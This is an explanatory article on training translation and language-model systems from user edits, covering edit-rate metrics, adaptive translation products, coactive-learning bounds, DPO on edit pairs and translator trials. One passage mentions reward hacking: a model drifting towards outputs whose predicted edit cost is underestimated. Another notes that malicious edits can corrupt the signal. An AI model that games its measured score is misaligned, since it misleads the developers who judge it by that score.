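# Learning from user corrections: when human edits become a training signal

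## What a correction is and how a system can learn from it

Learning from user corrections means changing software already in use, such as a translation engine, a coding tool or a chat assistant, based on how users respond to its errors. A correction here is anything a user does that shows an output should have been different, including rewriting a sentence, marking an error, giving a low rating, deleting a suggestion or complaining in the next message.

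Much of the careful measurement of corrections comes from professional translation, where many translators revise a machine's draft instead of working from the source text alone. They call this post-editing, and the revised text a post-edit. A developer can train a system on the differences between the machine's draft and the post-edit.

### One edited sentence

In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) had ten people, most of them translation students, review German machine translations of TED talks. The system translated "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald." The only real error was the adjective, because German uses *dick* for a thick book but *dicht* (dense) for a thick forest. A post-editor changed the sentence to "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald," which fixes the adjective but also unnecessarily replaces the plain "es war" ("it was") with a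 longer, more formal phrase. Kreutzer and colleagues class the sentence as over-editing, also called over-correction, which means changing text that was already acceptable.

The usual measure of how much a person changed is the edit rate, or hTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), which Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced. It takes the smallest number of edits that turn the machine's text into the person's version and divides by the length of that version. An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or the move of a whole phrase, and punctuation marks count as words. In the forest sentence the post-editor substituted three words (*war*, *ein* and *dicker* gave way to *handelte*, *einen* and *dichten*) and inserted two (*sich* and *um*). The post-edit has seven words and a full stop:

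hTER = 5 / 8 = 62.5%

If the post-editor had changed only the adjective, the result would have been "Es war ein dichter Wald.", with one edit over six tokens, or about 17%. The measure alone doesn't distinguish these two cases. Snover and colleagues knew this, so they coached their annotators to change as little as possible and warned that rates are much higher without coaching, which post-editors at work don't get. They also divided the number of edits by the average length of independent translations, so that nobody could lower the rate by writing a longer post-edit. Dividing by the post-edit's own length is a common simplification.

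BLEU, a widely used automatic score for machine translation, does not require an editor. It counts how many of the machine's words and short word sequences also occur in reference translations that people made independently, and a higher score is better. The reference for this sentence was "Auf der Insel war dichter Wald" ("There was dense forest on the island"). The faulty draft shares three of its six tokens with that reference and the post-edit only two of its eight, so the draft scores higher on word overlap even though the post-edit fixes its mistake. Researchers therefore compute BLEU over whole test sets, where it is still only a rough guide.

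### From keystroke to changed behaviour

An engine that ignores the edit will produce *dicker Wald* again. How to prevent that depends on how the engine works. Munteanu (2016), then a research director at the British translation-software company SDL, traced one French edit through the company's product. The source was "No further requirements are needed", the engine offered "Pas d'autres exigences sont requises", and the translator changed this to "Aucune exigence supplémentaire n'est nécessaire". SDL's engine was statistical, so it assembled sentences from a large table of phrase pairs. The software aligned the English words with the words of the post-edit and extracted new pairs, such as "further" with "supplémentaire". Some candidate pairs were bad, such as "are" with "n'est", which is almost never right outside this sentence because "n'est" carries a negation. Statistical features helped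 the software choose the good pairs, which the engine could use from the next segment on.

A neural engine has no such table. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the source and the words so far, and its behaviour rests on millions of numerical weights. Changing it usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Kreutzer and colleagues did this with 1,035 corrected sentences, adjusting the weights to raise the sum, over every word of every post-edit, of

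log p(word | source sentence, preceding words of the post-edit)

Applied to the forest sentence, this makes both *dichten* and *handelte* more probable. The formula gives the two words equal weight, even though *dichten* repairs an error and *handelte* is only a stylistic choice.

Imitating the edited text is one option. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the same edit also yields a preference pair, which is two outputs for one input with one marked as better. Training on pairs pushes the model towards the better output relative to the worse one. This suits partial edits, because a half-repaired text is a poor example to copy but still better than the draft. The third option is to measure the amount of editing and train the model to produce drafts that need less of it. For the forest sentence, a developer could record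 the whole German post-edit as a target, record only that it is better than the draft, or record the number five as the amount of editing.

### Post-editing, interactive translation and adaptive translation

In ordinary post-editing, the engine translates each sentence once and the translator corrects the result. Interactive machine translation proposes new continuations while the translator types. Adaptive machine translation changes its later output based on the translator's edits. In *Measuring Immediate Adaptation Performance for Neural Machine Translation*, Simianer, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) describe the strict form of adaptation, in which the system learns from the correct translation of each sentence immediately after attempting it. They note that users notice how often a system repeats a mistake they have already fixed.

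A tool can be interactive or adaptive without being both. SDL's tool was adaptive, but its users post-edited in the ordinary way. The American start-up Lilt built a tool that was both. In *Interactive and Adaptive Computer Aided Translation*, DeNero describes using it as an entirely different experience from post-editing.

Research papers on interactive translation date from the 1990s, but commercial adaptive systems came to market around 2017. SDL showed its engine at a conference in Austin in the autumn of 2016, and by January 2017 Lilt's *2017 Machine Translation Quality Evaluation Addendum* (2017) listed it, as part of the translators' program Trados Studio 2017, among the systems compared. NICT (2018), a Japanese research institute, surveyed the European market and named three adaptive systems: Lilt, SDL and ModernMT, which began as a project with European Union funding. All three merged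 the translation engine with the translation memory, the database of past translations that professionals already kept. Machine Translate's wiki article *Adaptive machine translation* lists later launches by Amazon (2020), SYSTRAN (2021) and Language Weaver (2022). It also says that adaptive translation first became practical with neural engines, but SDL's engine was statistical. Controlled trials have since tested the vendors' promise that translators would have less to retype.

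### The kinds of correction

A full edit carries the most information because it contains the text the user wanted, but it does not show why the user made the change or what the user knew that the machine did not. In some work, that gap in knowledge is large. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical encounters in which software drafted part of the visit note from the conversation and a clinician revised it. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input does not support, for instance because the clinician had seen a lab result. An edit that adds a lab result may be accurate, but a model trained on it learns to write down lab results it has never received.

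Human edits are also scarce. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 report on a translation model, gives this as the reason developers turn to edits by language models, and takes the same approach.

Kreutzer and colleagues had the same participants highlight the wrong words in some sentences and correct others, and a correction took about five times as long as a marking. A marking shows which words are wrong but not what should replace them, and it cannot show a missing word or wrong word order. Even so, fine-tuning on either kind of data raised the translation model from 23.9 to 24.6 BLEU, when training on markings penalised the marked words and rewarded the rest.

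A rating gives a single number for the whole output, without showing where the errors are or how to fix them. Kreutzer and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the share of words that each post-editor had changed, and training on that share also reached 24.6 BLEU. Those numbers came from careful word-by-word editing, which a user does not do when clicking a star rating, so the result does not show that star ratings can replace edits.

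Acceptance and deletion are implicit feedback: the developer reads a signal from behaviour, and the user states no judgment at all. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how that keypress can become a training signal. In their simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

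0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when it has more than a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The signal costs the user no extra effort. It also leaves out why the programmer pressed the key, and whether the code turned out to work.

Silence is even harder to interpret, because people leave both when they have what they came for and when they give up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a program that scores a user's reaction to an assistant from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right), with a separate label for unclear cases. In one set-up with simulated customers, the program receives the customer's last words and whether the customer then left or replied.

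Corrections in chat are typically follow-up complaints. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort them into four types, following earlier work: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says it is wrong and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half the users' messages in later turns contained feedback. Detecting feedback automatically is error-prone. The language model GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels only 49% of the time when choosing among these four types, praise and no feedback.

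A clear complaint can give a model information it would not work out alone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked a small model to improve them. The model repaired 78% of the errors when it saw a simulated user's complaint and 43% when it did not.

### Where the lesson is kept, and for whom

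After reading a correction, a developer has to choose where to store it, and that choice determines whether the lesson affects one user, one organisation or everyone.

| Place | Takes effect | Usual scope | Undoing one lesson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation memory or user memory | At once | Whoever shares the memory | Delete the entry |
| Examples in the prompt | At the next request | The user whose edits the tool retrieves | Remove the example |
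| Per-user adapter | After a short training run | One user or organisation | Discard or retrain the adapter |
| Weights of a shared model | After hours at the fastest | Everyone | Return to an older version, or retrain |

When corrections are stored in a memory, the engine does not change. ModernMT's *Understanding Adaptive Machine Translation*, a vendor's account, describes an engine that consults any translation memory the user points it to and takes in new corrections without a separate training step. According to the same account, makers of general-purpose engines typically update them no more than once a year, and post-editors repeatedly fix the same errors in the meantime.

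Language models allow a similar method, because they can imitate examples in their instructions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CHORUS*, built a translation tool that logs each small edit, estimates the effort it took from pauses, keystrokes and second attempts, and places the top five edits in the prompt for later sentences. Each lesson is easy to inspect and remove, but it is lost if its edit falls outside the top five.

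An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the main model stays fixed. Each user can have one, and switching it off restores the original model exactly. But what the adapter learns from different corrections is spread across the same weights, so nobody can identify a single weight that stores one correction, such as *dichter Wald*.

The weights of a shared model have the same problem, on behalf of everyone at once. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show how even a complaint can reach them. In their example a user wants YES or NO to the question whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet." and objects: "I said YES or NO only." The method runs the model over its own answer a second time with the objection in view, and gives each word i of the answer the score

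Aᵢ = log [ p(wordᵢ | conversation, objection, earlier words) / p(wordᵢ | conversation, earlier words) ]

Words that become less likely given the user's objection, such as the superfluous "water is wet," get a negative score, and training makes them rarer. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the method on 14,000 logged conversations to change a model for everyone, and on simulated individuals to fit it to one person's taste. The calculation is the same either way, so someone has to decide separately whether a person's complaints should change the model for everyone or only for that person.

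It is not obvious from a complaint whether the correction should apply to other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a reasonable correction that should not change the recipe for everyone else. They had a language model judge whether real complaints should apply to all future users with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% should. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. Jeong and colleagues similarly distinguish global edits from personal ones, such as a clinician's preference for bullet points.

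A single edit can mix a correction that everyone would want with one that only some would. *Dichten* is right for every reader of German, while *handelte sich um* is at most one translator's preference. Separating the two is more urgent when a system updates quickly. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its shared coding model every five hours, after automatic tests. These tests act as an approval gate, a check that a correction or an updated model must pass before it takes effect. A translator who has corrected a word wants the correction to hold in the next sentence, but a company with many customers has reason to review it first. The developer therefore has to decide which corrections to learn from, for whom, how fast, and after what check.

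## Theory: what an edited text can teach a model

People usually stop editing a machine's draft once it serves their purpose, so the result is better than the draft but seldom the best possible text. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, worked out when a system can still learn from such partial edits to produce nearly the best output, and how many edits it needs.

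### Learning from a better answer instead of the best one

In each round of coactive learning, the system receives a request, such as a sentence to translate, and presents an output. The user responds with a version they like better. Every output has a utility U, a number for how much the user values it. The system never observes U and learns only that the user's version has a higher utility than its own.

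Call the draft y, the user's version ȳ and the best possible output y*. Two numbers, α and ξ, describe how good an edit is:

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ

The bracketed term is the gap in quality between the draft and the best translation. If α is 0.5, an edit has to close half of that gap, and the slack ξ is the amount by which it falls short. Suppose a draft is worth 0.6 and the best translation is worth 1. At α = 0.5, an edit that raises the draft to 0.8 needs no slack, while one that lowers it to 0.5 has a slack of 0.3. Any edit fits the formula with enough slack, so bad edits are allowed but add to the total slack.

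The learning rule assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features. For a translation, the features φ(y) might include its length and a score for fluency. The user's true weights, w*, are unknown. The system keeps its own weights w, starting from zero, presents whichever output scores highest under them, and after each correction changes them to

w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y)

Features that are stronger in the correction gain weight, and features that are stronger in the draft lose it. Shivaswamy and Joachims measure success by average regret, which is how far the system's outputs fall short of the best ones on average over T rounds. They proved that

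average regret ≤ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_T) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

Here R is the greatest length a feature vector can have and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's weight vector. Each correction adds a step of length at most 2R to w. Because the system always presents the output it scores highest, the step never has a positive component along w, so after T rounds the length of w is at most 2R√T. Each correction also increases the dot product of w and w* by exactly the utility gained. The total utility gained therefore can't exceed 2R√T‖w*‖. Since the missing quality is at most 1/α times the sum of the utility gained and the slack, dividing by T gives the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims also showed that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

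Without slack, only the second term remains, and it falls to a target ε after (2R‖w*‖/αε)² rounds. If R‖w*‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1,600 rounds at α = 0.5 and 40,000 at α = 0.1. Because α is squared, edits that recover a fifth as much increase the bound by a factor of 25.

The bound describes the worst case. An edit required to recover only a tenth of the missing quality often recovers more. In simulations with search-engine data from Yahoo, regret was higher at α = 0.1 than at α = 1, but by much less than the tenfold difference in the bound.

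The second term of the bound also grows by a factor of √k if the system waits for k corrections before each update. A developer who collects corrections in batches of 100, perhaps to review them first, may in the worst case need 100 times as many corrections for the same guarantee.

### What a steady rate of bad edits does

The first term of the bound is the average slack divided by α. This term shrinks towards zero if bad edits eventually stop, but it doesn't shrink if they keep coming at the same rate.

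Suppose a tenth of all edits lower the quality of the text by 0.2, and the rest recover half of what is missing. The average edit then changes the quality by

0.9 × 0.5 × (missing quality) − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.45 × (missing quality) − 0.02

The bound also holds for averages over what a user might do, so these edits count as having α = 0.45 and a slack of 0.02. The first term is 0.02/0.45, or about 0.044, however many edits the system has seen. Progress stops there because the average edit no longer improves drafts that lack only 0.044. If the good edits recover a tenth of the missing quality instead of half, the first term rises to 0.02/0.09, or about 0.22. Light editing therefore slows learning and also makes the lasting quality loss from the same bad edits five times as large.

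The real error may be lower than the bound. But Shivaswamy and Joachims did see regret level off above zero when they simulated corrections from relevance labels that no weighted sum of features could reproduce. The slack in that experiment came from the model's limits rather than user carelessness.

An earlier study also provided some evidence about real people. In it, 16 students answered ten questions using Google, and a program turned their clicks into corrections by moving every clicked result to the top of the list. The new list was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, judged against rankings by five human assessors. This held even for students who had unknowingly received the results in reverse order. Rewriting a paragraph is harder than choosing a link, so we can't assume the 10% figure applies to edits.

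### From weighted features to language models

Sokolov, Riezler and Cohen (2015), in *A Coactive Learning View of Online Structured Prediction in Statistical Machine Translation*, extended the bound to statistical translation engines, which can build the same sentence from different sets of phrases. They had 10,881 French sentences with English machine translations and human post-edits, but they simulated the edits in their main experiment. They tuned a set of ideal weights on 2,000 of the post-edits, then had a program return the first translation in the engine's list of its 1,000 best translations that recovered enough quality under those weights. Regret fell towards the same minimum for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. It fell more slowly for the weaker edits, but the difference was again far less than tenfold.

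Edits that improved the text under the ideal weights did not always improve it by a human standard. For 5,725 training sentences, the program found an edit that met the condition at α = 0.1 without slack. These edits brought the text closer to the human post-edit in 52% of cases and moved it further away in 24%.

The engine could produce only 29% of the human post-edits, so Sokolov and colleagues had to substitute translations that it could produce. Learning did not converge when they used the closest available match to the post-edit, but it did when they chose substitutes that were close to the post-edit and that the engine also scored highly. Neural engines don't have this problem because they give every text some probability.

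A language model's preferences are not a weighted sum of a few features. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) keeps the slack term and replaces the second term with the total loss of whatever method learns from the pairs, divided by αT. The method incurs a loss each time it ranks a worse text above a better one. Nobody can calculate this loss in advance for a large language model, so the theorem can guide the design of a method but doesn't guarantee how fast the method will learn.

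Tucker and colleagues' method, CoRLL, treats each edit as a preference pair and trains the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is a standard technique for such pairs, and it measures the model's changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. They simulated the user with an expert model that they had already trained for the task, and treated the expert's scores as the true utility. In one version, the expert wrote five texts and returned the one that beat the draft by the smallest margin. In another, it rewrote only the end of the draft, sometimes just the last five tokens (words or pieces of words). Both kinds of edit improved a 7-billion-parameter summariser and a 13-billion-parameter assistant.

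GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the summariser trained on minimal improvements to the untrained one in 67% of comparisons. It preferred the conventionally trained summariser to the untrained one in 56%. In conventional training, a simulated labeller picks the better of two texts written by the model itself. Part of the difference is probably because the edits contained text by an expert, while the conventional pairs contained only the model's own.

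The expert couldn't always beat the draft. In a noisy version of the experiment, it returned its best attempt anyway, as if it were an improvement. As the models got better, the share of these backward pairs rose above 35% for summaries and above 45% for the assistant. The models still improved, and GPT-4 preferred the summariser as often as before. The theory helps to explain this, because slack measures how much quality an edit loses, and an expert's near miss loses little. The result gives no reason to expect that a model would still improve if 45% of the edits introduced serious errors.

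In general, as a model improves, a larger share of users' edits can be harmful, even if the users are as careful as before. Suppose users repair half of a model's wrong drafts and spoil 2% of the right ones. When the model is wrong half the time, 1,000 drafts yield 250 repairs and 10 spoiled texts. When it is wrong only 4% of the time, they yield 20 repairs and about 19 spoiled texts, so nearly half of the edits make a right draft wrong.

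### Three uses of one edit

The forest sentence provided three training signals: a text to imitate, a preference pair and a cost. Misra and colleagues defined an objective for each and proved when it works. They say they know of no earlier theory about edits, although Shivaswamy and Joachims had named corrected machine translations as an example in 2012.

Let π(y | x) be the probability that a model writes y in response to request x, and let π_ref be the model that wrote the logged drafts. With the edited text as a target, the objective is the average of log π(ȳ | x), the same fine-tuning that Kreutzer and colleagues applied to post-edits. To use the preference pair, a developer applies DPO and maximises the average of

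log σ( β log [π(ȳ | x) / π_ref(ȳ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability and β controls how far the model may move from π_ref. To use the cost, the developer first fits a function f(x, y) that predicts the amount of editing, by least squares, and then trains the model to minimise the average of

f̄(x, y) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

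Here f̄ is a pessimistic version of f that gives each text the highest cost assigned by any predictor consistent with the logs. Without this precaution, the model could move towards texts whose cost the predictor underestimates. This would be a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing the task better.

Misra and colleagues judge all three by the same ideal model, π*, which needs little editing and stays near the starting model:

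π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(−c(x, y)/β)

where c(x, y) is the amount of editing that users do to y on average.

### The balance equation

Edits reveal this ideal only if users behave in a regular way. Let q(ȳ | x, y) be the probability that a user who receives y changes it to ȳ. The balance equation requires, for any two texts, that

q(ȳ | x, y) / q(y | x, ȳ) = π*(ȳ | x) / π*(y | x)

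If the ideal model would write *dichter Wald* four times as often as *dicker Wald*, users must change *dicker* to *dichter* four times as often as they make the opposite change. Users may make bad edits, but only at the rate the equation sets. Misra and colleagues also assume that a user has a probability of at least γ of writing the best text outright, whatever the draft.

The equation matters because DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one text to another depends only on the difference between the two texts' scores. Conventional preference data contain two texts written by the language model and a label showing which one is preferred. With user edits, the language model wrote one text and the user wrote the other, so using the Bradley-Terry model needs a new justification.

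A pair of texts A and B can enter the logs in two ways: the model writes A and the user changes it to B, or the model writes B and the user changes it to A. The share of such pairs that favour B is

π_ref(A) q(B | A) / [π_ref(A) q(B | A) + π_ref(B) q(A | B)]

The balance equation allows π*(B) and π*(A) to replace the two editing probabilities. Writing each π* as π_ref · e^(−c/β) then puts the product π_ref(A) π_ref(B) into every term, where it cancels. What remains is

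σ( [c(A) − c(B)] / β )

which is the Bradley-Terry model with the amount of editing as a negative score.

Suppose the engine outputs *dicker* in 60% of cases and *dichter* in 20%, and users change *dicker* to *dichter* 40% of the time and *dichter* to *dicker* 10% of the time. For every 100 cases, the logs then contain 24 pairs that favour *dichter* and 2 that favour *dicker*, so *dichter* is preferred in 92% of the pairs. If the balance equation holds, DPO can recover the difference in cost from that share.

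### What each use can and cannot achieve

Misra and colleagues proved that editing closes at least a share γ of the distance between the model's drafts and the ideal. A model that copies the edited texts perfectly can still fall short of the ideal by the remaining distance, and more logs of the same kind only make it better at copying partly corrected texts. A developer who retrains the model and collects edits to its new drafts shrinks the distance again. Three such rounds leave at most an eighth of the original distance if γ is 0.5, but may leave 86% if γ is 0.05.

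Preference pairs have no such floor, because with enough logs DPO gets as close to the ideal as the developer wants. The number of logs needed depends on how well they cover the texts that the trained model might write, and the proof relies on the balance equation. Partial edits therefore slow down preference learning but don't limit its accuracy, as they do for imitation.

The proof for learning from the amount of editing requires that the logs include drafts resembling the ideal model's outputs, and that the amount of editing is simple enough to predict. It does not use the balance equation.

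A developer seldom knows in advance which conditions hold, so Misra and colleagues suggest training several models and choosing among them during use. They treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing. After trying each model once, the program always picks the one with the lowest value of

(average edit cost so far) − b √(log t / N)

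where t is the number of requests so far, N is how often this model has handled one, and b sets the appetite for exploration. With b = 0.2 and t = 100, a model with an average cost of 0.40 over 60 requests gets a value of 0.34. One with an average of 0.45 over only 10 requests gets 0.31, so it has the next turn. As the evidence builds up, the bonus for rarely used models matters less.

### Experiments with simulated users

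The test tasks come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Its framework, PRELUDE, gives an assistant documents to summarise or notes to turn into emails. The user has hidden preferences that vary with the source of the document, such as bullet points for an encyclopedia page or an informal tone for a friend's personal problem. The assistant isn't told the source, and its only evidence of the preferences is how the user edits its drafts.

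Gao and colleagues also proposed a method, CIPHER, that does not change the model's weights. After an edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, and CIPHER stores the description with a numerical summary of the request. For a new request, CIPHER retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier requests, merges them and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read and change what CIPHER has learned. If the user barely edits a draft, CIPHER treats the description it has just used as confirmed and stores it, because a language model asked to explain an empty edit would wrongly describe the user as having no preferences.

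Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the user. Across 200 requests per task, it edited CIPHER's drafts less than drafts from the comparison methods. When they asked GPT-4 to edit a draft directly, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the user's preference. They therefore had it first check whether the draft met the preference, and edit only if it didn't.

Misra and colleagues adapted the two tasks and simulated the users with the language model Qwen 3 32B. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 logged edits to summaries and 10,000 to emails. Thorough users edited towards every hidden preference, while partial users edited towards a random few. In the final test, all users were thorough. The table gives the number of word edits divided by the length of the draft, averaged over 200 requests and three runs.

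| Training method | Summaries, thorough users' edits | Summaries, partial users' edits | Emails, thorough users' edits | Emails, partial users' edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

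Imitation behaved as the theory predicts on summaries, where training on thorough edits cut later editing by almost half and training on partial edits hardly reduced it. On emails, the difference between thorough and partial edits was small. Training on preference pairs worked well for emails, but with thorough edits to summaries, the resulting summaries needed more editing than those produced without training, which the theorem does not predict. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions.

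Combining the two objectives worked best for summaries. The bandit was not the best method in any column, but it stayed fairly close to the best one. Its largest gap was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for the combined objective, which is no real difference with three runs. Both also did well when a different language model played the user in the final test. Nobody has tested the cost objective on these tasks, because the pessimistic predictor is impractical to compute.

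Every user in these experiments was a language model with the preference written into its instructions. Misra and colleagues leave a study with human users to future work.

### Missed errors, taste and malice

When a user overlooks an error and leaves the draft unchanged, the effect depends on how the method uses edits. Training on the draft as a target makes the model more likely to repeat the error. Using the draft and the final text as a preference pair has no effect, because the two texts are identical and their terms in the DPO formula cancel. The coactive rule also leaves the model's weights unchanged. If the method measures edit cost, the draft scores zero, the best possible score, and CIPHER stores it as a confirmed success.

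The problem affects the ideal model as well as single drafts, because Misra and colleagues define that model by how much users edit. Suppose a fluent mistranslation has an average edit cost of 0.05, because few users notice the error, and a correct but clumsy translation has an average edit cost of 0.30. With β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies the odds of the mistranslation against the correct version by e^2.5, or about 12. More data brings a trained model closer to this ideal. How much this matters depends on how often real editors miss errors, which annotation studies have measured.

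Edits can mislead a model when they reflect inconsistent taste. A translator with steady preferences roughly fits the balance equation, and the ideal model then shares those preferences. But suppose an editor swaps "es war" and "es handelte sich um" half the time, whichever one the engine wrote. If the engine writes "es war" in 300 drafts and the longer phrase in 100, the logs contain 150 changes towards the longer phrase and 50 away from it. Three quarters of the pairs favour the longer phrase, although the editor changes both phrases at the same rate and the Bradley-Terry model would predict an even split. The imbalance only reflects how often the engine wrote each phrase. Two groups of translators with opposite tastes would produce the same logs, so pooling their edits can teach a model a preference that the users as a whole do not have.

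The equation also fails when edits are malicious, and the logs alone aren't enough to tell a user who turns good texts into bad ones from an honest user with strong opinions. The cost objective doesn't need the equation, but it doesn't protect against malicious edits either, because an attacker who rewrites good drafts raises their measured cost.

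## Trials with translators: whether learning from edits saves work

In trials with translators, systems that learned from each corrected sentence produced drafts that needed less editing. It is less clear that they saved time, because translators' practice and the differences between them often affected speed more than the system's learning did. Most of these trials took place between 2014 and 2020, before large language models were commonly used for translation.

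### How one correction changes the next translation

Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, tested a neural engine that changed after every sentence. Once a translator had confirmed a correction, the software adjusted the engine's weights by a gradient step before translating the next sentence:

new weights = old weights + η × gradient of log p(post-edit | source sentence)

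For each weight, the gradient measures how much a small increase would raise the log-probability of the post-edit. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move. This is ordinary fine-tuning on post-edits, done one sentence at a time.

The effect is easiest to follow in the last layer of the network. At each position, the engine summarises the source sentence and the words so far in a vector h. It scores every candidate word by the dot product of h with that word's own weights. If the engine gave the translator's word a probability of p, the step adds η(1 − p)h to that word's weights. It also subtracts ηqh from the weights of every other word, where q is that word's probability. At a later position with the vector h′, the translator's word therefore scores higher by

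η(1 − p) (h · h′)

The dot product h · h′ is large when the two positions are similar, as they are when a technical term recurs in the same document, so repeated terms gain most. A word to which the engine already gave a high probability hardly changes, because 1 − p is close to zero.

One of the patents in the trial described a cutting machine with "blades". The engine wrote *Schaufeln*, the blades of a shovel or turbine, and a student changed this to *Klingen*, the blades of a knife. Suppose the engine had given *Klingen* a probability of 0.2 and *Schaufeln* 0.7, and that h · h′ is 20. At the learning rate of 0.05 that Karimova and colleagues used, one step raises the score of *Klingen* by 0.8 and lowers that of *Schaufeln* by 0.7. The odds of *Klingen* against *Schaufeln* go from 2:7 to about 9:7, which makes the right word the more probable one. At a learning rate of 0.001, the same change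 would take about 50 such corrections.

The real engine did switch to *Klinge* in the next sentence, but it used the singular. It also got the sentence structure wrong, making the blade rotate instead of the whole knife assembly.

In *Online Learning over Time in Adaptive Neural Machine Translation*, Etchegoyhen, Ponce and colleagues (2021) gave an English–Spanish engine up to 100,000 simulated corrections. High learning rates helped from the first correction, but quality tended to fall as the updates accumulated. Low rates were more stable but helped less with the early sentences. A rate of 0.05 was a reasonable compromise for two of the four update rules they tried.

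The update is fast enough for live work. In *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2019), the engine made two gradient steps after each sentence, which took 0.45 seconds on a server without a graphics processor. The translators noticed that the engine carried over their corrections to product names, vocabulary and grammar, so most of their remaining edits were to style. They also noticed that it sometimes "forgot" a specialist term, plausibly because each new sentence changes the same weights that store earlier corrections.

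### Putting earlier edits in the prompt

*Online Neural Automatic Post-editing for Neural Machine Translation* (Negri, Turchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a second model that corrects a translation engine's output. For each new sentence, the model looks up the most similar earlier correction and, if the match is close enough, trains on it briefly before producing its own version. It then trains again on the human correction of the new sentence.

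A system built on a large language model can skip the training and put the retrieved correction in the prompt. *TULUN* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for languages with little digital text. A conventional engine drafts the translation and a language model revises it. The prompt contains glossary entries that share words with the source and the past translations whose source text is most similar. Users can see which entries the tool retrieved, fix wrong glossary entries, and save finished translations to the memory.

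The two methods generalise differently. A gradient step for *Klingen* affects every position with a similar vector, perhaps including a sentence about turbines where *Schaufeln* was right. A stored example only has an effect when the search finds it, so it does less damage elsewhere, but the search can miss it when it would have helped. Wang and colleagues' CHORUS tool ranks past edits by how much effort they took, so a difficult correction to a term that never appears again can take one of the five places in the prompt.

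Merx and colleagues tested their tool on medical texts in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, and on disaster-relief material in Bislama, a language of Vanuatu. The average ChrF++ score, which counts matching words and character sequences, rose by 16.9 or 22.4 points over the engine alone, depending on the engine. Most of the gain came from adding a language model. The language model alone, with ten fixed examples, averaged 45.0, and the better of the two full systems averaged 47.9.

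Retrieved material can also make translations worse. In a separate test on general texts in Rundi, the tool scored 1.3 points below the engine alone, because the language model used the glossary to make wrong substitutions. Without the glossary, the tool scored slightly above the engine. These tests do not measure how much work the tool saves a translator, because they all used existing glossaries and translations, and only two people rated the tool's usability.

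### Less editing, but not clearly less time

Bentivogli, Bertoldi and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Adaptive Machine Translation for Human Post-Editing*, had 16 professionals correct machine translations of legal and computing texts from English into Italian and French. Each translator worked on the same document with a fixed engine and with one that learned from edits. The engine that learned reduced the edit rate by up to 10.6%.

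A lower edit rate could mean that translators were leaving more errors uncorrected. Bentivogli and colleagues therefore ran a manual evaluation, which found that the adaptive engine's drafts were better and that the final translations did not differ significantly. A weakness of the design is that translators who see a document for the second time may remember how they solved its problems.

Karimova and colleagues avoided this by giving each document to two different people, each working with a different version of the engine. Over five days, 29 translation students corrected about 4,500 sentences from patent titles and abstracts that the engine had translated from English into German. Learning from the corrections lowered the edit rate by 5.0 percentage points from 35.5% and saved about 12 of the 73 keystrokes and mouse clicks per sentence.

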